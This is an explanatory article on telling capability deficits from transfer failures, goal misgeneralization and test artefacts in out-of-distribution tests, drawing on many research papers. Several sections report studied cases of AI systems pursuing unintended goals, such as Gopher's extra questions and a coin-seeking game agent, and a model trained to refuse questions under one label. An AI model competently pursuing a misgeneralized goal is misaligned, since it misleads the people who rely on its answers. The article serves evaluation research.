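# Telling missing skills apart from generalization failures in out-of-distribution tests

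## What can go wrong when a model fails on unfamiliar tests?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses inputs that differ systematically from the examples a machine-learning model learned from. Models that do well on familiar inputs often do badly on such tests, for several possible reasons. The model may lack a skill that the new inputs require. It may have the skill but not use it on those inputs, or use it in pursuit of the wrong goal. Sometimes the model answers correctly but the test is scored incorrectly. Evaluators, the people who design and interpret these tests, want to know which of these happened, because more training does little for a model that already has the skill and doesn't fix scoring errors.

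### Training data and distribution shift

A developer trains a model to add by supplying many sums with their answers, rather than by writing down the rule for addition, as a programmer could in ordinary software. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, a little at a time, until its outputs match the answers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in much the same way from very large collections of text, except that the procedure adjusts them to predict what comes next.

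A model's *training distribution* describes which kinds of examples appear in its training data and how often. If every example adds two-digit numbers written in digits, "34 + 18" is typical of the distribution and "thirty-four plus eighteen" is outside it. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades researchers tested language models mostly by randomly splitting one pool of data into a training set and a test set. The test items are new but of the same kinds as the training items, so a model can score highly by relying on quirks found throughout the pool.

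*Distribution shift* is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the test. Hupkes and colleagues describe it with a standard piece of probability. Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct answer. The chance of meeting the two together is then

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

where $p(x)$ is how common the input is and $p(y \mid x)$ is how likely each answer is to be the correct one for that input, which amounts to the task itself. Under *covariate shift*, the kind that researchers study most, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ stays put. Going from digits to words is a covariate shift: "twenty plus six" may never have occurred in training, but the answer is still 26. The other factor can move too. "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara.

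It can be hard to establish whether a particular test is OOD for a particular model. Hupkes and colleagues found numerous studies that assume a shift without checking, sometimes because the training data are private, and they call this *assumed shift*. For models trained on a large share of the internet, there may be little text that is strictly new. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem in a toy case by training a model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then testing it on stories with typos added. Unfamiliar tests can also become familiar. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some tasks in this widely used set of programming problems.

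### Four causes of one low score

Suppose a small language model is trained on some ordinary text and then on many sums written in digits. It gets 98 of 100 new digit sums right. When its developer rewrites the same 100 sums in words and formats them as a school worksheet, with lines like "Question 14 (3 marks): twenty plus six", the model gets 15 right.

The example is invented, but real models show drops of this size. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,000 additions and subtractions in four notations. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

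One possible cause is a *capability deficit*, meaning the model lacks a skill that the test requires. Perhaps the addition model never learned that "twenty" stands for 20. If the developer shows it the word alone and asks for the number, it guesses, and rewording the question doesn't help. The model may add perfectly but still fail the worksheet because it can't read number words. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, where they rewrote the numbers in 336 sums in 20 other numeral scripts, including Bengali and Thai. To check whether the models could read these scripts, they also asked each one to convert numbers from them into ordinary digits. Three of the five small models converted 4% of the numbers or fewer. One of those three, Qwen3 4B, could at its best match much larger models on sums in ordinary digits, so it lacked the ability to read the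 scripts, not to do the arithmetic. Developers can fix a deficit by teaching the missing skill, which for the addition model means training on examples that contain number words.

Suppose instead that the model turns "twenty" into 20 whenever the developer asks, and adds 20 and 6 without trouble, yet answers "twenty plus six" with 31. This is a *transfer failure*. The skills are there in familiar settings and the model does not exercise them in the new one. Reddy and colleagues' four large models, released in 2024 and 2025, looked much like this. They could mostly read the scripts, with average conversion accuracy between 77% and 92%. Yet swapping the digits inside a sum cut their average accuracy by roughly 66 to 87%. (The averages conceal a few real deficits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted only 7% of numbers in Osmanya, a rare script for Somali.)

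Changes to the prompt recovered much of the loss. Naming the script made no difference, while a list pairing each unfamiliar digit with its ordinary equivalent helped most. Because the list does some of the reading for the model, the recovery is better evidence that the models can add than that they can read the digits. This matters less for the many scripts that the models had already converted without error. In a companion experiment, Reddy and colleagues kept ordinary digits and changed only the commas, points and spaces between them. Two worked examples in the prompt then raised accuracy by 20 to 60%. Two examples are hardly enough to teach a model long multiplication, so it could probably already do the arithmetic and needed to see what form the answer should take. The usual remedy for a transfer failure is a prompt, or a little further training, that connects the new format to a skill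 the model already has.

De Varda and colleagues looked for the same thing inside the models. In each model, they found the 1% of internal units that contributed most to its answers on digit sums, then measured how much those units contributed when the sums were written in words. Answers were almost always wrong when the units contributed little, and more often right, though far from reliably, when they contributed more. This fits the idea that the models have an addition skill but the new format fails to trigger it. It does not settle the cause, though, because the units would presumably also contribute little if a model could not read "veintidós".

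In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) constructed a case where missing knowledge is not a plausible explanation for failure. They took a small model and a set of multiple-choice questions, and put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of each question. They first trained the model to imitate two characters equally often. Alice answers under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Then they rewarded correct answers under label A only, and the model came to behave like Alice. On identical questions, accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while accuracy under label B fell from 40% to zero. The setup is artificial and doesn't show how often such failures arise on their own, but it does show that a model can score zero on questions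 it has the skill to answer.

In *goal misgeneralization*, the model competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training. In the addition model's training data, the only numbers on each line were the ones to add, so pursuing "work out the sum" or "add up every number in digits" earned the same score. On the worksheet, these goals can lead to different answers. Given "Question 14 (3 marks): twenty plus six", the model answers 17 because it adds the question number to the marks, even though it can read "twenty" and add correctly.

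In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "x + y − 3", each with exactly two unknowns for the model to ask about. Given "6 + 2", Gopher responded "What's 6?" before producing the correct 8. It had learned the goal of asking at least one question first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains goal misgeneralization with the standard example, which comes from a video game. An agent trained on levels where a coin was always in the same place went to that place when the coin was elsewhere.

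Shah and colleagues use "goal" to describe behaviour, and do not require that the model represent the goal internally or want anything. With enough ingenuity, one can find a "goal" to match any set of wrong answers, so they require a non-trivial task on which the model scores almost perfectly. The answer 17 meets that standard if the same rule also predicts the model's answers to the other 99 questions. The answer 31 follows no such rule. The line can still be hard to draw. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) think it is harder for models that learn from labelled examples than for agents that learn from rewards, because in agents it is easier to separate knowing how the environment works from knowing what earns reward.

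Lessons in number words would not help the model that answers 17. It needs training examples in which the right goal and the wrong one give different answers, such as sums with stray digits on the line. Even a few may help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. General improvements in skill can make the problem worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that an agent with a better model of its surroundings will plan more competently towards whatever goal it has, including a wrong one.

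Finally, the model may answer "26" and get no marks because the answer key contains "twenty-six" and the grading program compares the two letter by letter. This is a *test artefact*, a failure caused by the test's format, limits or scoring rather than by the ability it is meant to measure. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found a large one in MGSM, a benchmark of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Scoring and translation errors caused most of this gap, which could be mistaken for a failure to carry mathematics from one language to another. In French, "2.000" means two thousand, but the scoring program read it as 2. Changing how the program read numbers recovered 10 points. Correcting the questions, some of which had been mistranslated (one German version dropped a "not"), recovered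 another 8.4. The gap with English shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions.

Programming tests can also be faulty. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions, so many valid solutions failed. Failures like these call for fixing the test rather than the model. Because the audit covered only problems on which a model had already struggled, the 59.4% figure overstates the share of bad problems in the whole benchmark, but it may be close to what an evaluator would find when reviewing a model's failures.

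### Conflicting names in the literature

Much of the alignment literature makes a coarser division. Ngo and colleagues contrast goal misgeneralization with *capability misgeneralization*, in which a model "acts incompetently out-of-distribution". That covers both the addition model that cannot read "twenty" and the one that can read it but answers 31. Shah and colleagues write of a *capability generalization failure* when a model is not capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. Their example is looser than this definition, which seems to cover only missing skills when read strictly. An agent that has learned to find its way around a 3D world gets stuck when the researchers flip its view upside down, and they label the result "capability misgeneralization". That label applies whether the agent lacks the skill of interpreting an inverted picture or has skills that it doesn't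 use when the picture is inverted.

The broad term was enough for these authors, who wanted to separate models that fail competently from models that merely fail, because the former can do more damage. An evaluator who asks whether a skill is missing needs a finer distinction. *Capability deficit* and *transfer failure* divide the broad category by whether the model can use the required skills under suitable conditions. How to establish that it can is a separate problem. *Generalization failure* then covers only transfer failure and goal misgeneralization, where the skills are present.

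Other papers define or name these failures differently. Shah and colleagues count the stuck agent as a generalization failure regardless of why it is stuck. Barzdukas and colleagues use "capability failures" for cases such as shortcut learning, where a model relies on a superficial cue that happened to work in training. An early version of Langosco and colleagues' paper called goal misgeneralization "objective robustness failure".

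### Several causes at once

A low score can have more than one cause at once. The addition model might have learned number words only up to twenty. It might also make carrying mistakes whenever a sum is in words, and lose a few more points because the answer key is strict. Training on number words would then raise its score of 15 only part of the way, and a developer who expected a full recovery might wrongly conclude that the training had failed.

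Reddy and colleagues sorted the errors in their experiment with commas and points into wrong arithmetic, failure to follow instructions such as rounding, correct values in the wrong format, and no answer at all. The mix of errors varied by model and prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked examples removed nearly all the wrong-format errors, and most of the remaining errors were wrong arithmetic. Peter and colleagues also found a remaining problem after they repaired their benchmark. The strongest models then scored almost the same across languages, but a smaller one, GPT OSS 20B, rose from 75.6% to 81.2% in Swahili while scoring 99.6% in English, and a faulty scoring program no longer explains a gap of that size.

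## When does a model count as having a skill it does not show?

To tell a capability deficit from a transfer failure, an evaluator has to decide which conditions are suitable for showing a skill. If the addition model fails on "twenty plus six" until its developer adds a hint to the prompt, it probably had the skill already. If it succeeds only after the developer trains it on a million more sums, it probably learned the skill from that training. Cases in between depend on what "having a skill" means, and researchers have proposed several definitions.

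### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated *competence*, what a speaker knows of a language, from *performance*, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with slips of the tongue. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

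Psychologists distinguish a missing skill from a hidden one by removing whatever might be blocking the skill and testing again. Babies who drop their toys may not know that things fall, or they may have poor control of their hands. In a test that needs no hand control, they stare longer at objects that float unsupported, so they evidently expect things to fall. In other cases, the failure remains after the obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some vocabulary but not syntax, which made a missing capacity the likelier explanation.

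Firestone wants researchers to treat machines the same way. Some image-labelling networks confidently classify certain patterns of visual noise as crossword puzzles. These answers seem less absurd given that the networks must pick from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. Fixed labels do not explain every failure. Nine networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same or different all scored at or near chance. Firestone takes this to be a real difference in capacity, because people and machines had the same two labels to choose from and the experimenters ruled out sharpness of vision as the cause.

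Another of Firestone's examples is harder to classify. Most image networks label a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images whose texture gave no clue to the category, and these networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that such networks could use shape all along but didn't need to. But the experimenters had to build a whole training set to get this result, and the training may have taught the networks to use shape. Chomsky's distinction can't resolve this because it doesn't specify how much help an evaluator can give before the help counts as teaching.

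### Quick tuning, compared with learning from scratch

Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if a developer can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning can mean rewriting the prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data. They need such a definition because they attribute a failure to the wrong goal only when the model was capable of pursuing the right one.

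They adapted it from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its programming model Codex. That paper required only that the tuning data be much smaller than the data used in pre-training, the long initial training on a huge body of text. This standard is lax because a million sums take up only a few megabytes, a tiny fraction of a web-sized training set, yet could well teach addition to a network that had never seen a number.

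Without the comparison to learning from scratch, nearly everything would count as a capability. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove something close to this for a tiny transformer, the type of network behind most language models, whose internal numbers are random and untrained. They prefix each input with a *soft prompt*, a list of vectors (rows of numbers) that need not correspond to any words. For any function in a broad class, roughly those without sudden jumps, some soft prompt almost surely makes the network approximate it, and longer prompts allow closer approximations.

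The construction shows where the skill comes from. Hsu and Lai take $n$ example inputs $x_i$ with their answers $y_i$ and turn each pair into one vector of the prompt. Given a new input $x$, the network then outputs approximately

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(x)\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i(x)}, \qquad w_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

This is a weighted average of the example answers. The examples nearest to $x$ count most, and $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. The network only averages answers that the prompt supplies. The prompt also needs a great many examples, and for a function that varies in ten dimensions, halving the error bound takes about 64 times as many, even with the best smoothness the theorem covers. Training also might not find such a prompt, a caution that *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention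 Is Enough?* (2025) gives about an earlier theorem of this kind.

The reply to the objection is to compare how much training the tuned model needs with how much a model starting from scratch would need. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, using models trained first on English text and then on Python. For a small model tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the English training was worth about 1,000 times that much extra Python. By their fitted formula, this multiplier shrinks to about 15% of its previous value each time the amount of Python grows tenfold.

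So the number of training examples a model needs means little unless it is compared with the number an untrained copy would need. Suppose an untrained copy of the addition model would need 200,000 worded sums to reach 90% accuracy. If the trained model gets there after 10, it almost certainly had most of the skill already. If it needs 1,000, that is still 200 times fewer than the untrained copy. If it needs 100,000, that is only half as many, and the model must have learned much of the skill during tuning. But if the untrained copy needed 100 million sums, 100,000 would be 1,000 times fewer.

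A model can learn a task far faster than an untrained copy even if it lacked one of the required skills beforehand. For example, a model that adds perfectly in digits but can't read "twenty" might learn the number words from a few dozen examples, since about thirty words cover every number below a thousand. It would then master worded sums far faster than an untrained copy, so the definition would count it as capable of them before that training. An evaluator who wants to detect the missing skill has to apply the definition to each required skill separately. An untrained copy might memorise the thirty words about as quickly, in which case the trained model had no head start on reading them.

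Prompts and training examples also need a common price. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score $\delta$ on a task $T$. They write $C(T_\delta)$ for the length without any model and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ for the length when the program can call on model $\theta$. The model's contribution is the difference:

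$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

On a benchmark of school mathematics, Vergara-Browne and colleagues brought the open model Olmo3 32B to 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of text. Nothing they tried got an untrained Olmo3 7B above 1.1%, so random networks are much less adaptable in practice than Hsu and Lai's theorem might suggest. But they see no principled point at which an adaptation stops being small, and they decline to choose one. They also can't measure $C(T_\delta)$, because they would have to find the shortest program that does school mathematics without a pre-trained model. The whole reply depends on that program's length, which is harder to estimate than the length of an adaptation.

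### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on philosophical work on human abilities. Under their *conditional analysis*, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They include trying because success alone can be a coincidence. A model told "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asked for 23 + 34 will answer correctly, but nobody would credit it with adding.

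A language model may not try to do anything in the human sense, so a test of behaviour is used instead. An output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when the evaluator alters the input in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same under alterations that don't. Suppose the prompt is "23 + 34". If the evaluator changes 23 to 24, a model that is adding answers 58, but a model instructed to output 57 still answers 57, so it wasn't trying to add. If the evaluator instead replaces "+" with "plus", the adding model gives the same answer as before, while a model that picks numbers at random probably won't.

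To evaluate a model, Harding and Sharadin would pose many questions under several sets of *background conditions*, such as different ways of wording the prompt, and discard every output that fails the test for trying. They would say the model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions.

This test distinguishes between the addition model's two wrong answers to the worksheet. Suppose the model that answers 31 to "twenty plus six" answers 32 to "twenty plus seven" and ignores changes to the question number. It is trying to add and failing, which is evidence that it can't add under those conditions, though reliable success with digits would still establish that it can add. Now suppose the model that answers 17 still does so when "twenty" becomes "thirty", but answers 18 when question 14 becomes question 15. It isn't trying to add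 the numbers in words, so its errors are no evidence that it can't.

Harding and Sharadin regard a tuned model as a new model, so for them a skill that appears after a little tuning is only indirect evidence that the original model had it. That evidence presumably weakens as the number of tuning examples rises from 10 to 100,000.

A model may show a skill only when it has a tool. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which turns a list of word fragments into scores for the next one. They treat an attached calculator as a background condition, unless evaluators keep it in place for every evaluation, when it makes sense to treat it as part of the model. This settles what counts as the model, but an evaluator looking for the cause of a failure also needs to know whether the tool supplied the skill or removed an obstacle to using a skill the model already had.

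Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, count an obstacle as separate from a skill if it lies in parts of the system that don't normally contribute to the skill's success. A student who fails at mental arithmetic but succeeds with pen and paper still does the arithmetic, whereas a calculator would do it for them. So a calculator may remove an obstacle in a test of budgeting, but it replaces the skill in a test of multiplication.

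Giving a model extra computing time is less suspect than giving it a tool, because the extra time brings no outside information. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that had to complete a sentence about needing larger jars for some glow sticks "because the ___ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks" after more steps.

The hardest case for Harding and Sharadin's account may be a skill that works on half of equivalent phrasings. If a model always answers correctly when asked questions like "What is 23 + 34?" but never when asked ones like "Find the sum of 23 and 34", it has the capability, since one reliable way of asking is enough. If each phrasing works on a random half of the sums, no way of asking is reliable and the model lacks the capability. But their test for whether a model is trying doesn't count an answer as an attempt if rewording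 the question changes it, so the test excludes much of the evidence of unreliability and may overstate the model's ability. Harding and Sharadin do warn against ability claims that rest on a narrow range of attempts. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, both models would be capable if a little tuning made them reliable.

A model that never tries poses a different problem. A developer might train a model to refuse requests for hate speech so thoroughly that no prompt gets any out of it. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, yet it seems to have lost the ability. As a possible fix, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some action the model is reasonably likely to take would lead to success. The model that Barzdukas and colleagues trained to refuse under one label is an easier case, because it answered the same questions well under the other label.

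### What a finite test can certify

A claim that a model reliably succeeds at a task covers more questions than anyone will ever ask it. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) worked out when a limited number of questions can support such a claim. They define a capability over a *task family*, such as all sums of two whole numbers, and assume that the evaluator knows exactly what the family contains. They treat the model as a fixed black box, so the evaluator can't retrain it or look inside it, but can choose each question based on earlier answers.

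Average performance is the easier thing to certify. Suppose a developer wants to know a model's error rate in each of $m$ settings, all to within $\varepsilon$, with at most a probability $\delta$ of missing that accuracy anywhere. If the settings have nothing in common, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$, which is little better than testing each one separately. If they overlap, the developer can draw every question from one shared mixture and give each result more weight in the settings where that question is common. The number of questions needed is then at most proportional to

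$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $V$ measures how poorly the best available mixture covers the setting it covers worst. The guarantee holds for any model. Wu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on $V$ is unavoidable, provided that no setting leans heavily on questions the mixture almost never draws. The developer must know how common each question is in every setting, however, so an unforeseen distribution shift falls outside the guarantee.

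It is much harder to certify that a model always follows a rule. Suppose each input is a string of $n$ bits, and the evaluator wants to count the inputs the model gets wrong, to within $M$, by asking $T$ questions. Wu and colleagues prove that if $n$ is large enough and

$$T\,(2M+1) \le 2^{\,n-2}$$

then no procedure can do this with a success rate of two in three for every model in a class of fairly simple logic circuits. Their proof compares a perfect model with one that fails only on a hidden run of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs. With so few questions, there is at least a 75% chance that none lands in the run, and then the two models' answers are identical. The faulty circuit can be simple, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers.

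A pair of numbers below about a million takes 40 bits to write down. By this formula, a model that adds a million such pairs correctly could still fail on a run of about 275,000. That is only one pair in four million, so its average accuracy would still be nearly perfect, but the evaluator couldn't certify that it always adds correctly.

The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that trained networks hide failures like this. Wu and colleagues expect a similar result for neural networks but haven't proved one. Knowing more about the model can make certification easy. Suppose the evaluator knows that the model computes a parity function, meaning that it reports whether some fixed selection of the bits contains an odd number of 1s. A model that uses the wrong selection answers incorrectly on exactly half of all inputs, so a test of twenty random inputs would miss the error only about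 one time in a million.

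## Why can a low score not reveal its own cause?

Even if an evaluator knew the addition model's answer to every possible question, those answers would still fit several explanations, some based on a flaw in the model's skills and others on a flaw in its goal. An ordinary test score is even less conclusive, since it can also fall just because the new questions are harder.

### One behaviour, several explanations

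Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. The machine has to allow for mistakes, since someone who loses at chess probably didn't want to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe an agent in two parts. A *reward function* $R$ gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents the agent's goal. A *planner* $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the agent's ability and all of its errors. The result is a *policy* $\pi$, which lists what the agent does in every situation:

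$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees only $\pi$ and wants to know both $p$ and $R$. Different pairs of values can produce the same $\pi$, just as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both equal 12.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. One such planner ignores its reward function and always outputs $\pi$. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any goal. The proof uses no facts about people, so it applies equally to trained models.

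Take the addition model that adds up every number in digits, and so answers 17 to question 14 (3 marks) on the worksheet. Call the answer it gives the digit total. At least three agents would behave this way:

| Agent | Value of the digit total | Value of any other answer | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, aims for the digit total | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest value |
| Anti-rational, aims to avoid the digit total | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest value |
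| No goal | 0 | 0 | Gives the digit total whatever the values |

No answer can distinguish the anti-rational agent from the other two, even though it seems implausible, because all three answer every question the same way. The theorem also allows an agent that aims for the correct sum and whose planner works on plain digits but fails on worksheets. This agent matters most to an evaluator because its answers are identical to those of the competent agent in the table. It has a capability deficit or a transfer failure, while the competent agent is a case of goal misgeneralization.

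When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Take any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour. A program containing both can produce the policy by applying one to the other, which needs little extra code. A few more lines then turn the policy into any agent in the table, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. So if $(p, R)$ is any pair that fits, and $(p', R')$ is one from the table,

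$$K(p', R') \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $K$ is complexity and $c$ is a small constant. Even the simplest explanation is barely simpler than the ones in the table. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function is also cheap, so every sensible explanation has a rival of about the same complexity with the opposite goal.

The constant is small only in programming languages that can express these operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know it first.

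Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the agents in the table. It has to specify every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A small network may have no such biases. In that case the explanations would be roughly equal in simplicity, so an evaluator still couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

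### Assumptions that restore an answer

Testing the model in more settings would not reveal the cause, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent does in all of them. If question 14 becomes question 15, every agent in the table answers 18. Changes like this show which rule a model follows, and Harding and Sharadin's test for trying relies on them, but they can't show whether the rule is the model's goal or its mistake.

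More settings do help if the observer assumes something about the planner. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) assumes that the agent behaves optimally and that the observer can watch the same agent in several environments of the observer's choosing. If the observer can choose any environments, a small number is enough to remove the ambiguity that comes from seeing too few situations. The remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no preference.

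Under this assumption, the addition model answers 17 because it values 17 most, which rules out a missing skill before the test begins. Evaluators who read a benchmark score as a measure of ability assume the opposite, that the model always aims for the correct answer, which rules out a wrong goal. To tell a missing skill from a wrong goal, an evaluator needs a weaker assumption, such as that a model which reads "twenty" and adds 20 and 6 when asked separately can also do both on a worksheet. Shah and colleagues' appeal to quick tuning plays a similar role. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions* and argue that observation alone can't supply them. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

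A wrong assumption can lead to wrong conclusions. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning are wrong in most applications. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the model improved, so a roughly correct assumption may be good enough.

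An evaluator can also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. If her decision were a computer program, the difference would be visible. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, while the other estimates it from his behaviour and calls when it is below half.

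This works only if the evaluator knows that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, but the numbers inside a neural network have no labels. Watching her play when she knows his cards would also help. If she then folded a winning hand, she would seem to want him to win, provided she knows which hands beat which.

### When the new test is harder

A student who scores 90% on a school exam and 60% at an olympiad may have carried over every skill they have and scored lower only because the olympiad questions are harder. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of distribution shift, an evaluator needs to know what score to expect on the new questions without any shift.

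Koh and colleagues discuss this problem in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications. In one dataset, a model must find wheat heads in photographs of fields, and the test photographs come from countries absent from the training set. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to pick out. If a model trained on European fields does badly on North American ones, it might have done badly there even with North American training. The usual comparison, with the model's score on new European photographs, can't rule this out.

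A *matched baseline* is a comparison score on test items of the same difficulty, so that the shift is the only difference. Ideally, the evaluator would train a second model entirely on photographs from the test regions and give both models the same test. But this requires as many labelled photographs from the new regions as from the old, and that many are seldom available. Koh and colleagues instead replace part of the original training set with photographs from the test regions, and test on the remaining photographs from those regions. On wheat photographs, the model trained on the mixed set scored 63.3%, and the model trained only on the original set scored 49.6%.

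The 13.7-point gap is a fair estimate of how much the shift lowered the score. If anything, the estimate is low, because the mixed model had to learn both sets of regions at once and Koh and colleagues tuned its settings for the unfamiliar test. The mixed model still fell 36.7 points short of a perfect score, and a shift can't explain that shortfall.

Sometimes an ordinary baseline is good enough. For a dataset of wildlife photographs, Koh and colleagues randomly split a large number of cameras between training and testing, so neither group should be harder. Models scored 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from the test cameras.

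A matched baseline shows that the test is learnable, but not why a model failed it. The model that scored 49.6% may never have learned to separate crowded heads, or it may have the skill but fail to apply it in unfamiliar light. A matched baseline is also expensive because it requires training another model, which few evaluators of large language models can do.

### Splitting a drop into parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in performance into three parts without training the model again. Write $P$ for the training distribution, $Q$ for the test distribution, and $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ for the model's error rate on input $x$ in each. (This $R$ is an error rate, not a reward.) The two error rates can be compared only on inputs that occur in both places, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution $S$ in which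 an input is common if it is common in both:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The rise in the average error rate is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed answers}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}$$

Suppose the addition model takes a new test in which half of the sums are in words, and the answer key has mistakes that add 5 points to its error rate on sums in digits. The numbers are invented:

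| Kind of sum | Share of $P$ | Share of $Q$ | Share of $S$ | Error rate in $P$ | Error rate in $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no carrying | 75% | 25% | 60% | 2% | 7% |
| Digits, carrying | 25% | 25% | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| Words | 0% | 50% | 0% | none | 80% |

The average error rate rises from 4% to 45.5%. The shared mix contains more carrying, so at its old error rates of 2% and 10% the model would get 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2% of it wrong. Harder familiar sums therefore account for 1.2 points of the rise. The new answer key raises the error rate on the same mix to 10.2%, so the faulty key accounts for another 5 points. The remaining 35.3 points come from the unfamiliar sums in words.

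Real inputs don't fall into three neat groups, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to guess whether each input came from the training distribution $P$ or the test distribution $Q$. They then use its guesses to give more weight to training examples that resemble test examples, and vice versa. They tested this on a model that predicts employment from census data. Trained in West Virginia, the model was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to changed answers, 1.4 to unfamiliar people and 0.8 to harder familiar ones. Adding education to the data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

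In another trial, where the training data included nobody over 25, the method attributed 17.2 of 17.4 points to unfamiliar people. Cai and colleagues had again created the shift themselves, so the trials show that the method can detect a known shift, but they are weaker evidence that it would help an analyst find an unknown one.

The method can't tell a capability deficit from a transfer failure. In the invented example, the 35.3 points could come from either, or from worded sums being hard for every model. The method also fails when $P$ and $Q$ have no inputs in common, as when all the training sums are in digits and all the test sums are in words.

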